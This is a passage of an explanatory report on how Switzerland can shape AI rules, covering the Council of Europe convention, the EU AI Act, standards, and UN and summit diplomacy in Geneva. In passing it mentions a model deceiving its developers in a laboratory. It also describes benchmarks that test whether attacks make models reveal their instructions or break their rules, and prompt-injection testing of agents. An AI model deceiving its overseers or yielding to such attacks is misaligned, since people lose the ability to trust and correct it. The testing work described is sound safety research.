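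Schneider had more freedom in interpreting the committee's task. Its terms of reference called for a global view of the subject, but did not require as many countries as possible to sign. He wanted a treaty that would attract states from all regions. This goal strengthened the Americans, because their threat to stay away mattered only if the others wanted their signature. Schneider says all 46 member states also wanted a global treaty, and Hoxtell names Germany, France and Spain among the EU countries that preferred broad participation to a more ambitious text. The EU's 27 members had more than half of the votes, so the chair could not have pushed through a text they jointly rejected.

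Several participants nevertheless doubted the chair's neutrality. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that he and the Council of Europe's secretariat had promoted American arguments and put others aside. Francesca Fanucci, a legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, said in Swissinfo's *US stooge or neutral Swiss?* that "the proverbial Swiss neutrality was lost in the sessions at times". The Council of Europe rejected such claims as speculation.

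Schneider replied that the EU and other member states had spoken for longer than the United States and Canada. This is weak evidence, because more than 40 delegations will normally speak for longer than two. The US State Department's praise of him as "instrumental to the success of the convention" is also weak evidence, since the department had got most of what it wanted on companies. Dutch delegates' praise for the result is more informative, because their side had wanted the opt-out model.

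Euractiv also suggested a motive, which was that a diplomatic success might help Alain Berset, a former member of the Federal Council, become the Council of Europe's secretary general. He took up the post in September 2024. Schneider said he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years. Nobody has published evidence that the candidacy influenced the talks.

If a French diplomat had chaired the committee, the United States would still have refused binding rules for its companies, and the Commission would still have had no mandate on national security, so both clauses would probably look much the same. A chair who sympathised with the EU might have saved a detail, such as the review after a few years, which is missing from Article 3. She might also have tried to keep the drafting open, though several governments would have resisted.

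Schneider may have made the most difference by helping the committee finish on time, which may have secured the American signature. If the talks had dragged on for another year, Donald Trump would have been president when states could first sign. Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under Trump, and it probably would not have signed under him either.

Every other state accepted a weaker clause on companies partly to get the US signature, which has turned out to matter less than the negotiators hoped. Swissinfo had already reported in early 2024 that the US was unlikely to ratify the treaty, because ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If the chair had moved more slowly, the treaty might have been stricter, although the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan would still have objected.

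The Swiss delegation's influence is harder to detect. The delegation supported the winning model on companies, which suits the light regulation that the Federal Council chose a year later. But several large states were already on that side, so the outcome would probably have been the same if Switzerland had supported opt-out. The next opportunity to influence the convention is when the Conference of the Parties adopts its rules, including how much states must report and what role NGOs will have. The first states to ratify will write those rules, and at its current pace Switzerland will probably join too late to help write them.

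### What the treaty requires on extreme risks

The negotiators knew about the debate on extreme risks. The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, among the texts that inspired the negotiators. But the treaty contains no special rules for frontier models. It does not define dangerous capabilities, set a level of risk at which a developer must stop, or give foreign inspectors access to a model.

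The convention's general duties could still apply. An AI-assisted attack that shut down hundreds of hospitals would endanger patients' lives, so a state could hardly claim that the risk was unrelated to human rights. Under the treaty, it would have to assess such risks and take measures against them, which should be stricter where harm is more severe or more likely. It could fulfil this duty by requiring independent tests of powerful models, but also by much weaker measures. The December draft called for testing systems before their first use only "if appropriate", and the final version kept a similar qualification.

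The rules on bans weakened during the negotiations. A bracketed passage in the December draft would have obliged states to create mechanisms for banning or suspending certain uses of AI. According to the law firm CMS's *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*, the adopted treaty requires states only to consider whether a moratorium is needed.

The exemption for research is more serious for anyone worried about loss of control. Apart from provisions on safe innovation and international cooperation, the treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could therefore train a model with dangerous abilities before most of the treaty's duties applied. The treaty does cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These would probably include a test in which a model broke into a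 real hospital's network, but it is much less clear whether they would include one in which a model deceived its developers inside a closed laboratory.

The exemptions for defence and national security exclude military AI and much of intelligence services' work on cyberattacks. The treaty also does not currently bind the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers, because China did not take part in the negotiations and the United States is unlikely to ratify.

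States could add stricter rules later. The preamble says that further instruments may supplement the treaty, and the Conference of the Parties could adopt a protocol, an additional agreement on a specific subject. A protocol on extreme risks could define dangerous capabilities and require independent tests without reopening the compromises on other subjects. A treaty process like the one Linda de Ventura demands in the National Council would then have an existing legal framework to start from. But the treaty would first have to enter into force, and the states that host the main developers would have to join.

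## Whether a country outside the EU can influence EU AI rules

The EU AI Act will probably affect more Swiss companies than the Convention will, although Switzerland had no vote on it. EU governments and the European Parliament have settled the Act's broad duties. Other bodies are still working out the details, such as what counts as an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", and Swiss experts can take part in some of that work.

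### A Zurich company that ranks applicants in Munich

Under Article 2, the Act binds a company outside the EU mainly when the company supplies an AI system for use in the EU, or when its system runs elsewhere but someone uses the output in the EU.

If a Zurich company sells a manufacturer in Munich software that scores job applications, the EU AI Act applies because the company has supplied the system in the EU. If the company kept the software on its own servers in Zurich and sent the manufacturer only a ranked list, the Act would still apply, because the manufacturer would use the output in Munich. But if a Zurich insurer used the software to fill a job in Zurich, the Act probably wouldn't apply, even if one applicant lived in Munich.

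The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, so the Zurich company has many duties. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) sets out many of them. The company must manage the risks of its software, examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and document the software's potentially discriminatory effects. Its instructions must help the manufacturer's recruiters interpret the scores. The company must also appoint a representative in the EU. It can assess its own compliance without an outside test body, but violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The German government's draft law of February 2026 would make the Federal Network Agency the main supervisor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act implementing EU Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*.

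The manufacturer must also tell applicants that it uses the software, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the software played in the decision. Both rules apply even if a recruiter has the final say, whereas the corresponding Swiss rights cover only fully automated decisions. An applicant with a Kosovan surname would therefore have stronger rights in Munich than in Zurich, even if the same software ranked her in both cities. She might still benefit in Zurich if the software company corrected a bias to serve its German customers and sold the corrected version to everyone.

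### What the EU's delay means for Bern

These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which Airbus, Lufthansa and dozens of other companies had wanted, as reported by Ibrahim (2025), in *EU backslides on AI rules*. The change became law in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The main Swiss and European dates are now:

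- Spring 2027: Switzerland opens the consultation on its AI bill.
- 2 December 2027: EU duties begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment.
- 2 August 2028: EU duties begin for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices.
- Around the end of 2028: the Swiss bill may reach parliament.

Under the original dates, Swiss officials could have watched the EU apply its rules for months before publishing their own draft. Now they have to publish the draft before the EU starts applying those rules. They will probably see the first months of EU practice while they revise the bill, and they could still copy what works.

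The delay also makes it easier for Switzerland to wait. Ibrahim writes that EU data protection law prompted Switzerland to revise its own, and warns that the Swiss government could now find pretexts to slow down or quietly stall its work on AI. Swiss technology lawyer David Vasella considers the delay dangerous for people in Switzerland too, because harmful applications will continue to develop. He does support simplifying some burdensome rules. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the EPFL AI Center, called the Act "a premature sea of vagueness" and welcomed the Commission's plan.

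Salathé's criticism is a good reason not to copy the Act's vaguer passages, but it doesn't justify waiting. The Swiss bill is supposed to implement the Convention, which doesn't depend on the EU's timetable. A duty to tell applicants about a score is also clear enough to adopt before the EU finishes its technical standards.

### Product testing and the lesson of 2021

The Zurich software company does not need an outside test, but the maker of an AI-assisted heart monitor usually does. Switzerland and the EU have a mutual recognition agreement for products that need such tests. If their rules for a type of product are equivalent, a single certification from a Swiss test body is valid in both markets. The agreement covers 20 groups of products, and the two sides have to update it when the rules change.

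In May 2021, the EU declined to update the medical devices chapter of its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland. The Federal Council had broken off talks on a broader agreement with the EU on the day new EU rules for these devices took effect. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels. Certificates from Swiss test bodies no longer gave access to the EU market, so companies that had relied on them had to find a test body in the EU. These requirements made the devices more expensive to sell there, although they were as safe as before.

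AI can create the same problem for other industries. New EU machinery rules apply from January 2027 and require an outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning, such as a system that stops a robot arm when it detects a person's hand. If Switzerland and the EU haven't updated the machinery chapter by then, a Swiss machine builder might have to use a test body in the EU, as medical-device makers already do.

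An updated agreement would cover physical products, so it would not help the Zurich hiring company. It might, however, bring some EU AI rules into Swiss law. Recognition requires the two sides' rules to be equivalent, so the EU could expect Switzerland to match its requirements for AI in machines and medical devices. The Federal Council might then have to adopt parts of the AI Act's approach for these products, even though it has rejected a Swiss counterpart to the Act as a whole.

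### The Swiss–EU package in late 2026

The new Swiss–EU package would update the mutual recognition agreement, among others, according to Watson's *Bilaterale III*. The two sides signed the main agreements in March 2026. The Council of States approved them in the autumn by 31 votes to 11, with one abstention, according to Watson's *Trotz Ständemehr-Entscheid*. The chamber also voted 23 to 17 to require a majority of the cantons as well as of voters, which would make the agreements less likely to pass a referendum, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss senators flex muscles over EU treaty package* (2026).

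In November the National Council's foreign affairs committee backed the package by 15 votes to 9, with one abstention, but rejected requiring a majority of cantons in the popular vote. The full chamber will debate the main agreements in December. The two chambers cannot settle their differences before the end of the year, and the popular vote will probably not take place until 2028 because of the national elections in autumn 2027, according to cash.ch's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*. Swiss device makers may therefore face the EU's new AI duties in August 2028 without knowing whether the EU will recognise Swiss certificates again.

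The dispute is largely about dynamic adoption, under which Switzerland would take over future EU rules in the fields the agreements cover. According to cash.ch's *Ständerat tritt nach langer Debatte klar auf EU-Vertragspaket ein*, Beat Rieder, a Centre member of the Council of States, argued that no other country commits itself to adopting future law. His party colleague Benedikt Würth replied that Switzerland already adapts its law to the EU's, for instance under the Schengen agreements, and that being part of a market means following its rules.

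In return, Switzerland would get what the Swiss Federal Council calls a "decision-shaping right", which would let it present its interests while the EU is drafting a law, but not vote on it. Since the agreements do not cover the AI Act, this right would not help Switzerland change the rules on recruitment software. It could matter for the rules on AI in machines if officials in Bern notice a draft early enough. The National Council's committee wants a parliamentary office in Brussels, which might help with that.

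### Advice on standards without a deciding vote

Standards may matter more to the Zurich hiring company than the text of the Act. If it follows a European standard that the EU has accepted for this purpose, authorities presume that its software meets the requirements the standard covers. The company can interpret the law itself instead, as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains, but then it has to convince the authorities that its interpretation is right. Most companies will probably prefer to follow the standard.

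In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI. Their members are national standards bodies, including Switzerland's. Swiss experts can join the drafting committee's discussions, propose wording and comment on drafts.

But Switzerland no longer has a deciding vote on standards that the Commission requests. Since July 2023, only standards bodies from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, have made the final decisions, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480 and its impact* (2023). Norway is also outside the EU, but its vote still counts because it is in the EEA. The rule applies both to accepting the Commission's request and to adopting the finished standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*. The EU regulation behind the change aims to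 stop standards bodies outside the EEA from blocking decisions that those inside it support.

Experts settle most technical questions before the final vote, so losing the vote matters less than it might seem. An engineer who proposes a workable way to measure bias in recruitment software can influence the text whatever her nationality. But her employer has to pay for years of meetings, which is easier for Google than for a small Zurich software company or AlgorithmWatch CH. If Switzerland wants the public represented in these committees, it could pay for researchers and civil society organisations to attend.

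Anyone in Switzerland who wants to influence the EU's AI standards would have to act quickly. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the late standards sooner, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This gives companies more time to prepare, but it probably leaves less time for comments, which are Switzerland's main way to influence a standard. Swiss experts can also work on international AI standards, which the European organisations can adopt.

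### Research programmes and expert appointments

Swiss researchers can again take full part in most of the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe. A November 2025 agreement admitted Switzerland to it, retroactively from the start of that year, and to the Digital Europe Programme, which supports the use of digital technology. A group at ETH Zurich could, for example, lead a European project on testing AI agents and publish a method that regulators later adopt. The Swiss government can observe the committees that discuss the research programme's priorities but cannot vote, so Swiss researchers may have more influence than Swiss officials.

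Experts can also advise the EU as individuals, and can get important roles even if their country has no vote. The AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists who can warn the Commission about dangerous general-purpose models, and Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada, helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. No similarly prominent Swiss appointment is publicly documented. A Swiss expert in such a role would give their own scientific opinion and could not negotiate for the Swiss government, which has no seat on the board where EU governments coordinate how they apply the Act.

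### How the Code of Practice came about

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models was more open to outsiders than most EU law-making. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed, including companies, academics, civil society organisations and international observers. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office coordinated the process.

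The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and revised them after each round of comments. The final version followed on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. Swiss organisations, including Pour Demain, could advise on the same terms as others from outside the EU, but the final version needed approval from the Commission and the EU's governments.

The wording on discrimination changed substantially between drafts. The second draft put risks such as loss of human oversight in a main category and treated risks to fundamental rights as additional ones that developers should consider. According to Torchio and Goodger, critics objected that this made it optional to consider serious problems such as large-scale discrimination. The third draft weakened the second category further. The final text dropped the two categories, but Torchio and Goodger still want the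 next version to list discrimination explicitly. The final text also dropped protections for whistleblowers but kept outside assessments for many of the most powerful new models.

Industry also had privileged access to Commission meetings and special workshops, according to a report by the NGO Corporate Europe Observatory that Torchio and Goodger cite. Experts in the working groups complained that the Commission became much less transparent around the time of the third draft. A Swiss think tank could submit comments like everyone else, but it was unlikely to have as much access as a company whose refusal to sign would embarrass the Commission.

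No EU law regulates how the Commission draws up such codes, so it could run the next process differently. The Code is due for review by 2027. Developers don't have to give regulators a full report on a model until they release it, a gap that Swiss organisations could address. Torchio and Goodger recommend interim reports before release. A Swiss submission would be more useful if it included a tested example of such a report, perhaps written with the developers of Apertus.

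### How COMPL-AI turns legal duties into tests

COMPL-AI is the best-documented Swiss attempt to give regulators such technical work. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI published it on 16 October 2024, a month before the first draft of the Code. Martin Vechev works at both ETH Zurich and INSAIT. LatticeFlow AI sells tools for testing AI, so it had a commercial interest in showing companies that they need such tests.

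The team began with six principles from the Act's preamble, including robustness, transparency and non-discrimination. It then collected the duties under each principle, turned as many as possible into technical requirements, and chose existing benchmarks or wrote new tests to measure them. Labels show whether a requirement applies to high-risk systems, to all general-purpose models or only to those with systemic risk, so a company can find the ones that apply to it.

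Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Five examples show how they interpreted the law:

| Duty | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Resist manipulation | Do hand-written attacks make the model reveal its instructions or break its rules? | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| Tell people they are dealing with a machine | Does the model deny being human in 74 situations? | 0.36 to 1 |
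| Avoid discrimination | Do sex or other protected characteristics change its judgements and recommendations? | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Mark generated text | Can software recognise a hidden watermark, even after rewording? | 0 for every model |
| Protect personal data | Does the model complete private details from its training data? | 1 for every model |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 0.82. These models are now obsolete, but the weaknesses the team found in the tests still matter. The models got perfect scores on personal data because the test found no private details they had memorised. But the researchers had no access to most of the training data and had to guess which details to look for, so the scores do not show that the models protected personal data. The researchers also found no suitable test for whether a model can explain its answers or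 how easily people can correct its mistakes.

Averages cause another problem. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.89 for capabilities, 0.98 for judging its own certainty, 0.97 for admitting that it is a machine and 0 for marking its text. Its transparency score was therefore

(0.89 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0) / 4 = 0.71

which looks respectable despite the complete failure on one duty. The team weighted the requirements equally because the Act does not rank them. But a company can't make up for breaking one rule by doing especially well on another.

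Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the models fully complied with the Act, mainly because their developers had published too little about training and data. This conclusion rested partly on missing documents, which the developers might have been able to show a regulator in private. They also say that their scores cannot establish legal compliance until official standards exist.

The Zurich hiring company could use COMPL-AI to choose a language model, but it would learn little about its own product, because COMPL-AI tests only the model. The company would learn more by running its product on hundreds of pairs of applications that differ only in the surname. If applications with Kosovan surnames consistently scored lower, the company would have found a specific fault to correct before a German regulator found it.

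### How the Commission received it

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements", according to Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI*. Such attention was unusual for a university project, but the Commission did not make the tests official. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) also describes the framework among tools for evaluating language models.

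Neither response shows that COMPL-AI changed the Code or a standard. The Code requires developers to evaluate their models, but so does the Act, so similar passages in COMPL-AI and the Code would be weak evidence of influence. An institute in Bulgaria, an EU member, was involved in the project, which may have made EU officials more receptive to it. If so, Swiss researchers would have a reason to look for partners in the EU.

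### What a vote could change

Hannes Germann, an SVP member of the Council of States, asks of the Swiss–EU package which country delegates important parts of its legislation to foreign treaty partners. Companies that sell AI in the EU are already in a similar position. The Zurich software company has to follow rules on which Switzerland had no vote, whether or not voters accept the package. Rejecting it would leave parliament free to set different rules at home, but would not give Switzerland any more say in the rules that apply in Munich.

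Even as an EU member, Switzerland could rarely have decided the outcome alone, because it would have about 2% of the EU's population and most EU laws need the support of 55% of governments representing 65% of the population. But member governments can build alliances and trade concessions over several years. Switzerland could, for example, have argued for or against delaying the high-risk duties. A technical paper could not replace that influence, because the delay was a political choice between the interests of companies and those of people affected by their systems.

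Technical work has more influence when politicians have agreed on a goal but don't know how to measure it. The Act requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to manipulate them. AgentDojo, the prompt injection test from ETH Zurich, already measures this for AI agents, and a standards committee could adapt it faster than develop a new test. Providing such a test could influence the rules more than a single vote on the finished text, though there is no public evidence yet that a Swiss test has done so.

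Switzerland can get a vote on EU AI rules only by joining the EU, which even many supporters of the package oppose. Outside the EU, it can still take part in the technical work or leave that work to companies. Paying two or three specialists for a few years to attend standards meetings and adapt Swiss tests would cost little compared with certifying products twice. They would need to start before the committees finish the AI standards, because changing a published standard usually takes years.

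## What Geneva adds to global AI governance

Swiss experts can advise on the EU's AI rules, but Switzerland has no vote on them. The Federal Council hopes that hosting meetings in Geneva gives the country more say, though how much it gets depends on the event. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, and chose its main topics. For the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027, the Swiss government chooses the theme and most of the guests, and it can write the first draft of whatever they sign.

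### The institutions in the city

Nearly every state has a permanent mission to the UN in Geneva. A small country that cannot fly experts to every AI conference can therefore still send a diplomat to meetings held in the city. Many of these diplomats also deal with trade, health or the talks on autonomous weapons, so they may know how states have handled similar problems.

The UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has run the AI for Good summit since 2017 to show practical uses of AI in fields such as health care and disaster response. Switzerland co-hosts it. The 2025 edition drew more than ten thousand people from around 170 countries, according to the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025).

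In July 2026 the ITU launched an AI for Good Global Commission, whose 40-odd members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its task is to widen access to AI and build trust, not to regulate. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that an open letter criticised the absence of civil society and academics. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety researcher who signed it, argued that organisations working with vulnerable people hear about harm first.

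The International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Organization for Standardization, which write the international AI standards that European bodies can adopt, are also based in Geneva. But Switzerland has only one vote in each, like any other member.

The UN human rights office also works in Geneva. At a meeting of 180 people on 8 July 2026, it helped launch a project on building human rights checks into the design of AI products (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026). For recruitment software, that would mean checking for discrimination before customers use it.

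Swiss authorities founded the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) in 2019 to tell diplomats early about coming scientific advances. Its mission is to turn such forecasts into action and better decisions (GESDA, *2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit Impact Report*, 2025). Participants at its 2025 summit favoured "anticipatory governance", or preparing rules before a breakthrough instead of reacting to it (Heilprin, *Second Day 2025 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*, 2025). This approach comes rather late for AI, which is already in use. GESDA could still help by asking which abilities models may have in five years and which authority would deal with them.

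### The Simon Institute

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, with an office near the UN, tries to help diplomats understand frontier AI. Maxime Stauffer co-founded it in 2021 and has led it with Konrad Seifert. Stauffer had worked at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface and co-founded Effective Altruism Geneva, according to his profile on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. The institute initially worked on all kinds of global catastrophic risks and narrowed its focus to AI in 2023.

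By July 2022 the institute had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Future Fund closed a few months later, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy then became an important supporter and, according to Good Ventures, recommended a grant of $1,461,194 over two years. All three funders have prioritized extreme risks, so the institute, like the student groups in Zurich and Lausanne, depends on a few like-minded donors.

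The profile of the institute by Digital Watch lists much of what it has done for the UN and its member states:

- During the 2022–2023 review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risks, it wrote a study on risks from emerging technologies, including AI.
- In January 2023 it held a workshop on preparing the multilateral system for the future, and in September 2023 another on frontier technologies, with the UN Futures Lab Network.
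- Throughout 2024 it commented on drafts of the Global Digital Compact, in which states decided to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI.
- In 2025 it recommended how to design the two bodies.

At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the institute, which has American funding, held a side event with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Wang and Chen (2026) reported the event for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. People who praise Geneva as a meeting place have this sort of contact in mind, and it did not need the Swiss government.

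Training is probably the institute's most useful work. It has given a three-part briefing on AI governance to the missions in Geneva, and courses in English and French to those in New York. It also demonstrates AI systems live and explains specialised topics, such as how states could use control over computing power to govern AI. A mission with four diplomats may have nobody who can judge a proposed rule on AI testing. After a few hours of training, one of them could at least ask how the tests work and who would carry them out.

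The institute has opinions on the subjects it teaches. It trains diplomats, advises some of them privately and recommends how to design the bodies they negotiate about. A diplomat who learns about AI mainly from its courses may come to see loss of control as more pressing than discrimination, while another organisation's courses might have the opposite effect. The institute is also concerned about misinformation and bias, which makes a one-sided course less likely. It could reassure critics by publishing its teaching material.

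The evidence that the institute had influence is somewhat stronger than it is for Pour Demain in Brussels. The institute ran workshops to support negotiators of the scientific panel and the Dialogue, so it had access to them while they were working on the text. This does not prove that any of its ideas are in the final version.

### What the Global Dialogue may and may not do

The UN General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), governments and other participants meet for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. Topics include safe AI systems, human rights and open-source models, but not military AI. The meeting cannot adopt rules. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary at the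 end.

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they give the Dialogue a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report summarising existing research, so that governments can start from the same evidence. Their work resembles that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose secretariat is in Geneva.

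The General Assembly appointed the members from more than 2,600 candidates by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They took office in February 2026 and had a preliminary report ready for the first Dialogue. They warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to act, Stokel-Walker reports.

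### Who came in July 2026, and what they agreed on

The co-chairs' summary lists more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Co-chair Rein Tammsaar had earlier spoken of more than 4,000 people and 170 countries, according to Donmez (2026) in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*. The earlier numbers may include people who registered but did not attend. Either way, the Dialogue brought together far more governments than the G7 does.

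The participants had different priorities. Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group that put building capacity first, while most others put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity means computers, data and trained people, which many poorer countries lack.

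*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, identified a second division in the official statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law. The joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did the statements by Japan and Türkiye. The scholars considered access to AI the only recurring theme on which the UN could deliver commitments.

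The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas of emerging agreement from the co-chairs' summary: AI can help development if its opportunities are weighed against its risks; closing the gaps in computing power and skills takes sustained investment; AI systems should respect human rights and protect children throughout their life cycle; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Hardly any delegation would object to these statements, because they don't commit anyone to a particular action by a particular date.

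Civil society groups wanted the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of these is among the four areas. That is a poor result for people worried about fundamental rights and for those worried about extreme risks, but a two-day meeting of 163 delegations was unlikely to produce a list of bans.

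Smaller groups moved faster, and on the second day 17 states and several international organisations presented a coalition to protect children and their rights in the age of AI. Switzerland had not joined. Albert Rösti said it first had to wait for its bill on communication platforms, cash reported.

The Swiss role at the Dialogue was therefore mixed. Rösti spoke for about forty states of the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired in 2026, and demanded that AI be firmly anchored in human rights, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève aura lieu*. But he had reservations about contributing to a UN fund that would help developing countries build AI capacity, because the Federal Council had recently cut development aid and he did not want to make promises that it might later break. This was honest, but most governments at the Dialogue wanted capacity. Giving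 foreign researchers computing time, which is the purpose of ICAIN, would cost Switzerland less than giving money.

### Geneva against New York

Rösti told reporters that Geneva and New York had competed to host the first Dialogue and that he was "rather proud" Geneva had won. The win was partial because, under the resolution, the Dialogue alternates between the two cities. The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

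The New York session may be the more important, because its co-chairs, unlike those in Geneva, have a mandate to hold negotiations between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Both co-chairs are ambassadors to the UN in New York, so Swiss diplomats there will probably have better access to the talks than their colleagues in Geneva.

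During the same review, the General Assembly may decide whether and how the Dialogue continues. If it keeps the rotation, Geneva will host again in 2028. Switzerland has an interest in that, and a useful result at its own summit would help it argue for Geneva as a host.

### Plans for June 2027

The AI summits are separate from the UN. They began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the host government organises each one. In June 2025 the Federal Council announced that it wanted to host the 2027 summit. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president for that year, confirmed Geneva as the venue and called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

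The summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre, back-to-back with AI for Good. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives its motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and its two priorities as using AI for prosperity and progress for all and ensuring that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. This agenda is broad enough to cover almost anything, including an agreement on testing frontier models or a trade fair.

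The Federal Council has appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She directed CERN from 2016 to 2025 and knows how to get governments to pay for shared scientific equipment. She has overall charge of the preparations, and her tasks include attracting high-level guests and suggesting initiatives. Rösti's department leads the work inside the administration together with the foreign and economics departments. Gianotti cannot commit Switzerland to anything by herself, so ambitious ideas will need the Federal Council's approval.

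Rösti plans to invite the heads of state and government of the earlier host countries and of Switzerland's neighbours. From other countries, including the United States and China, he mainly wants the ministers responsible for AI. A minister who knows the subject can negotiate details that a president would leave to others, but a minister for digital affairs may be unable to promise anything about military secrets or export controls. Companies would attend parallel events about beneficial uses of AI. That is an odd place for frontier developers at a summit that is also about safety, because governments need the developers' consent to test new models before release.

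In June 2025 the government assumed that existing budgets and sponsors would cover the summit at no extra cost to the Confederation, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The estimate for the core summit is now about six million francs, which doesn't include the necessary follow-up work. Sponsors may not influence the agenda or the political results, according to PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027*. A public list of sponsors and amounts would let outsiders judge whether this rule works.

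The "Road to Geneva" events in the months before the summit will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Swiss researchers could use one of them to prepare a result for the summit. For instance, test institutes from several countries could attack the same AI agent with AgentDojo and compare their scores. If the scores differed, the institutes would have time to find out why, and the ministers could then endorse a method that had already worked.

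### What became of earlier summit promises

Each host has given the series a different emphasis. Digital Watch's *Weekly #251 AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) describes Bletchley as a summit about existential risk, Seoul as a balance between innovation and security, Paris as economic and social, and New Delhi as focused on development and inclusion. One output from each gives an idea of how long the results last:

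| Summit | Output | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | An international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI | Yes, with a new edition in 2026 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A promise by AI companies to publish how they manage severe risks | Partly: several companies published frameworks by the Paris summit, others missed the deadline |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI | Too vague to check |
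| New Delhi, February 2026 | A decision on the next hosts | So far, yes |

The scientific report has lasted because Yoshua Bengio led it and had staff. Governments only had to nominate experts and receive the result. Companies had to do more under the Seoul promise, but it set a deadline and required a public document, so outsiders could name those that had not delivered. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Bello, Xue and colleagues count both among the summits' early achievements.

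The Paris statement had 61 signatories, including China, France, Germany and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom, according to TV3's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. A government could do nothing afterwards and still claim to have kept it. The Paris summit also launched Current AI, the organisation that later helped build a chatbot on Apertus, and anyone can verify that Current AI exists.

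The choice of hosts is a modest result for the New Delhi summit, and Digital Watch wrote of "weak commitments". The summit was less than a year ago, so it may also be too early to judge what governments and companies promised there.

Bello and colleagues want to turn the improvised summits into a more formal series. Geneva would be a natural place for a small permanent secretariat that keeps a list of summit promises and follows up on them each year. Switzerland could fund a few employees without a large state's permission.

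### The Paris call of November 2026

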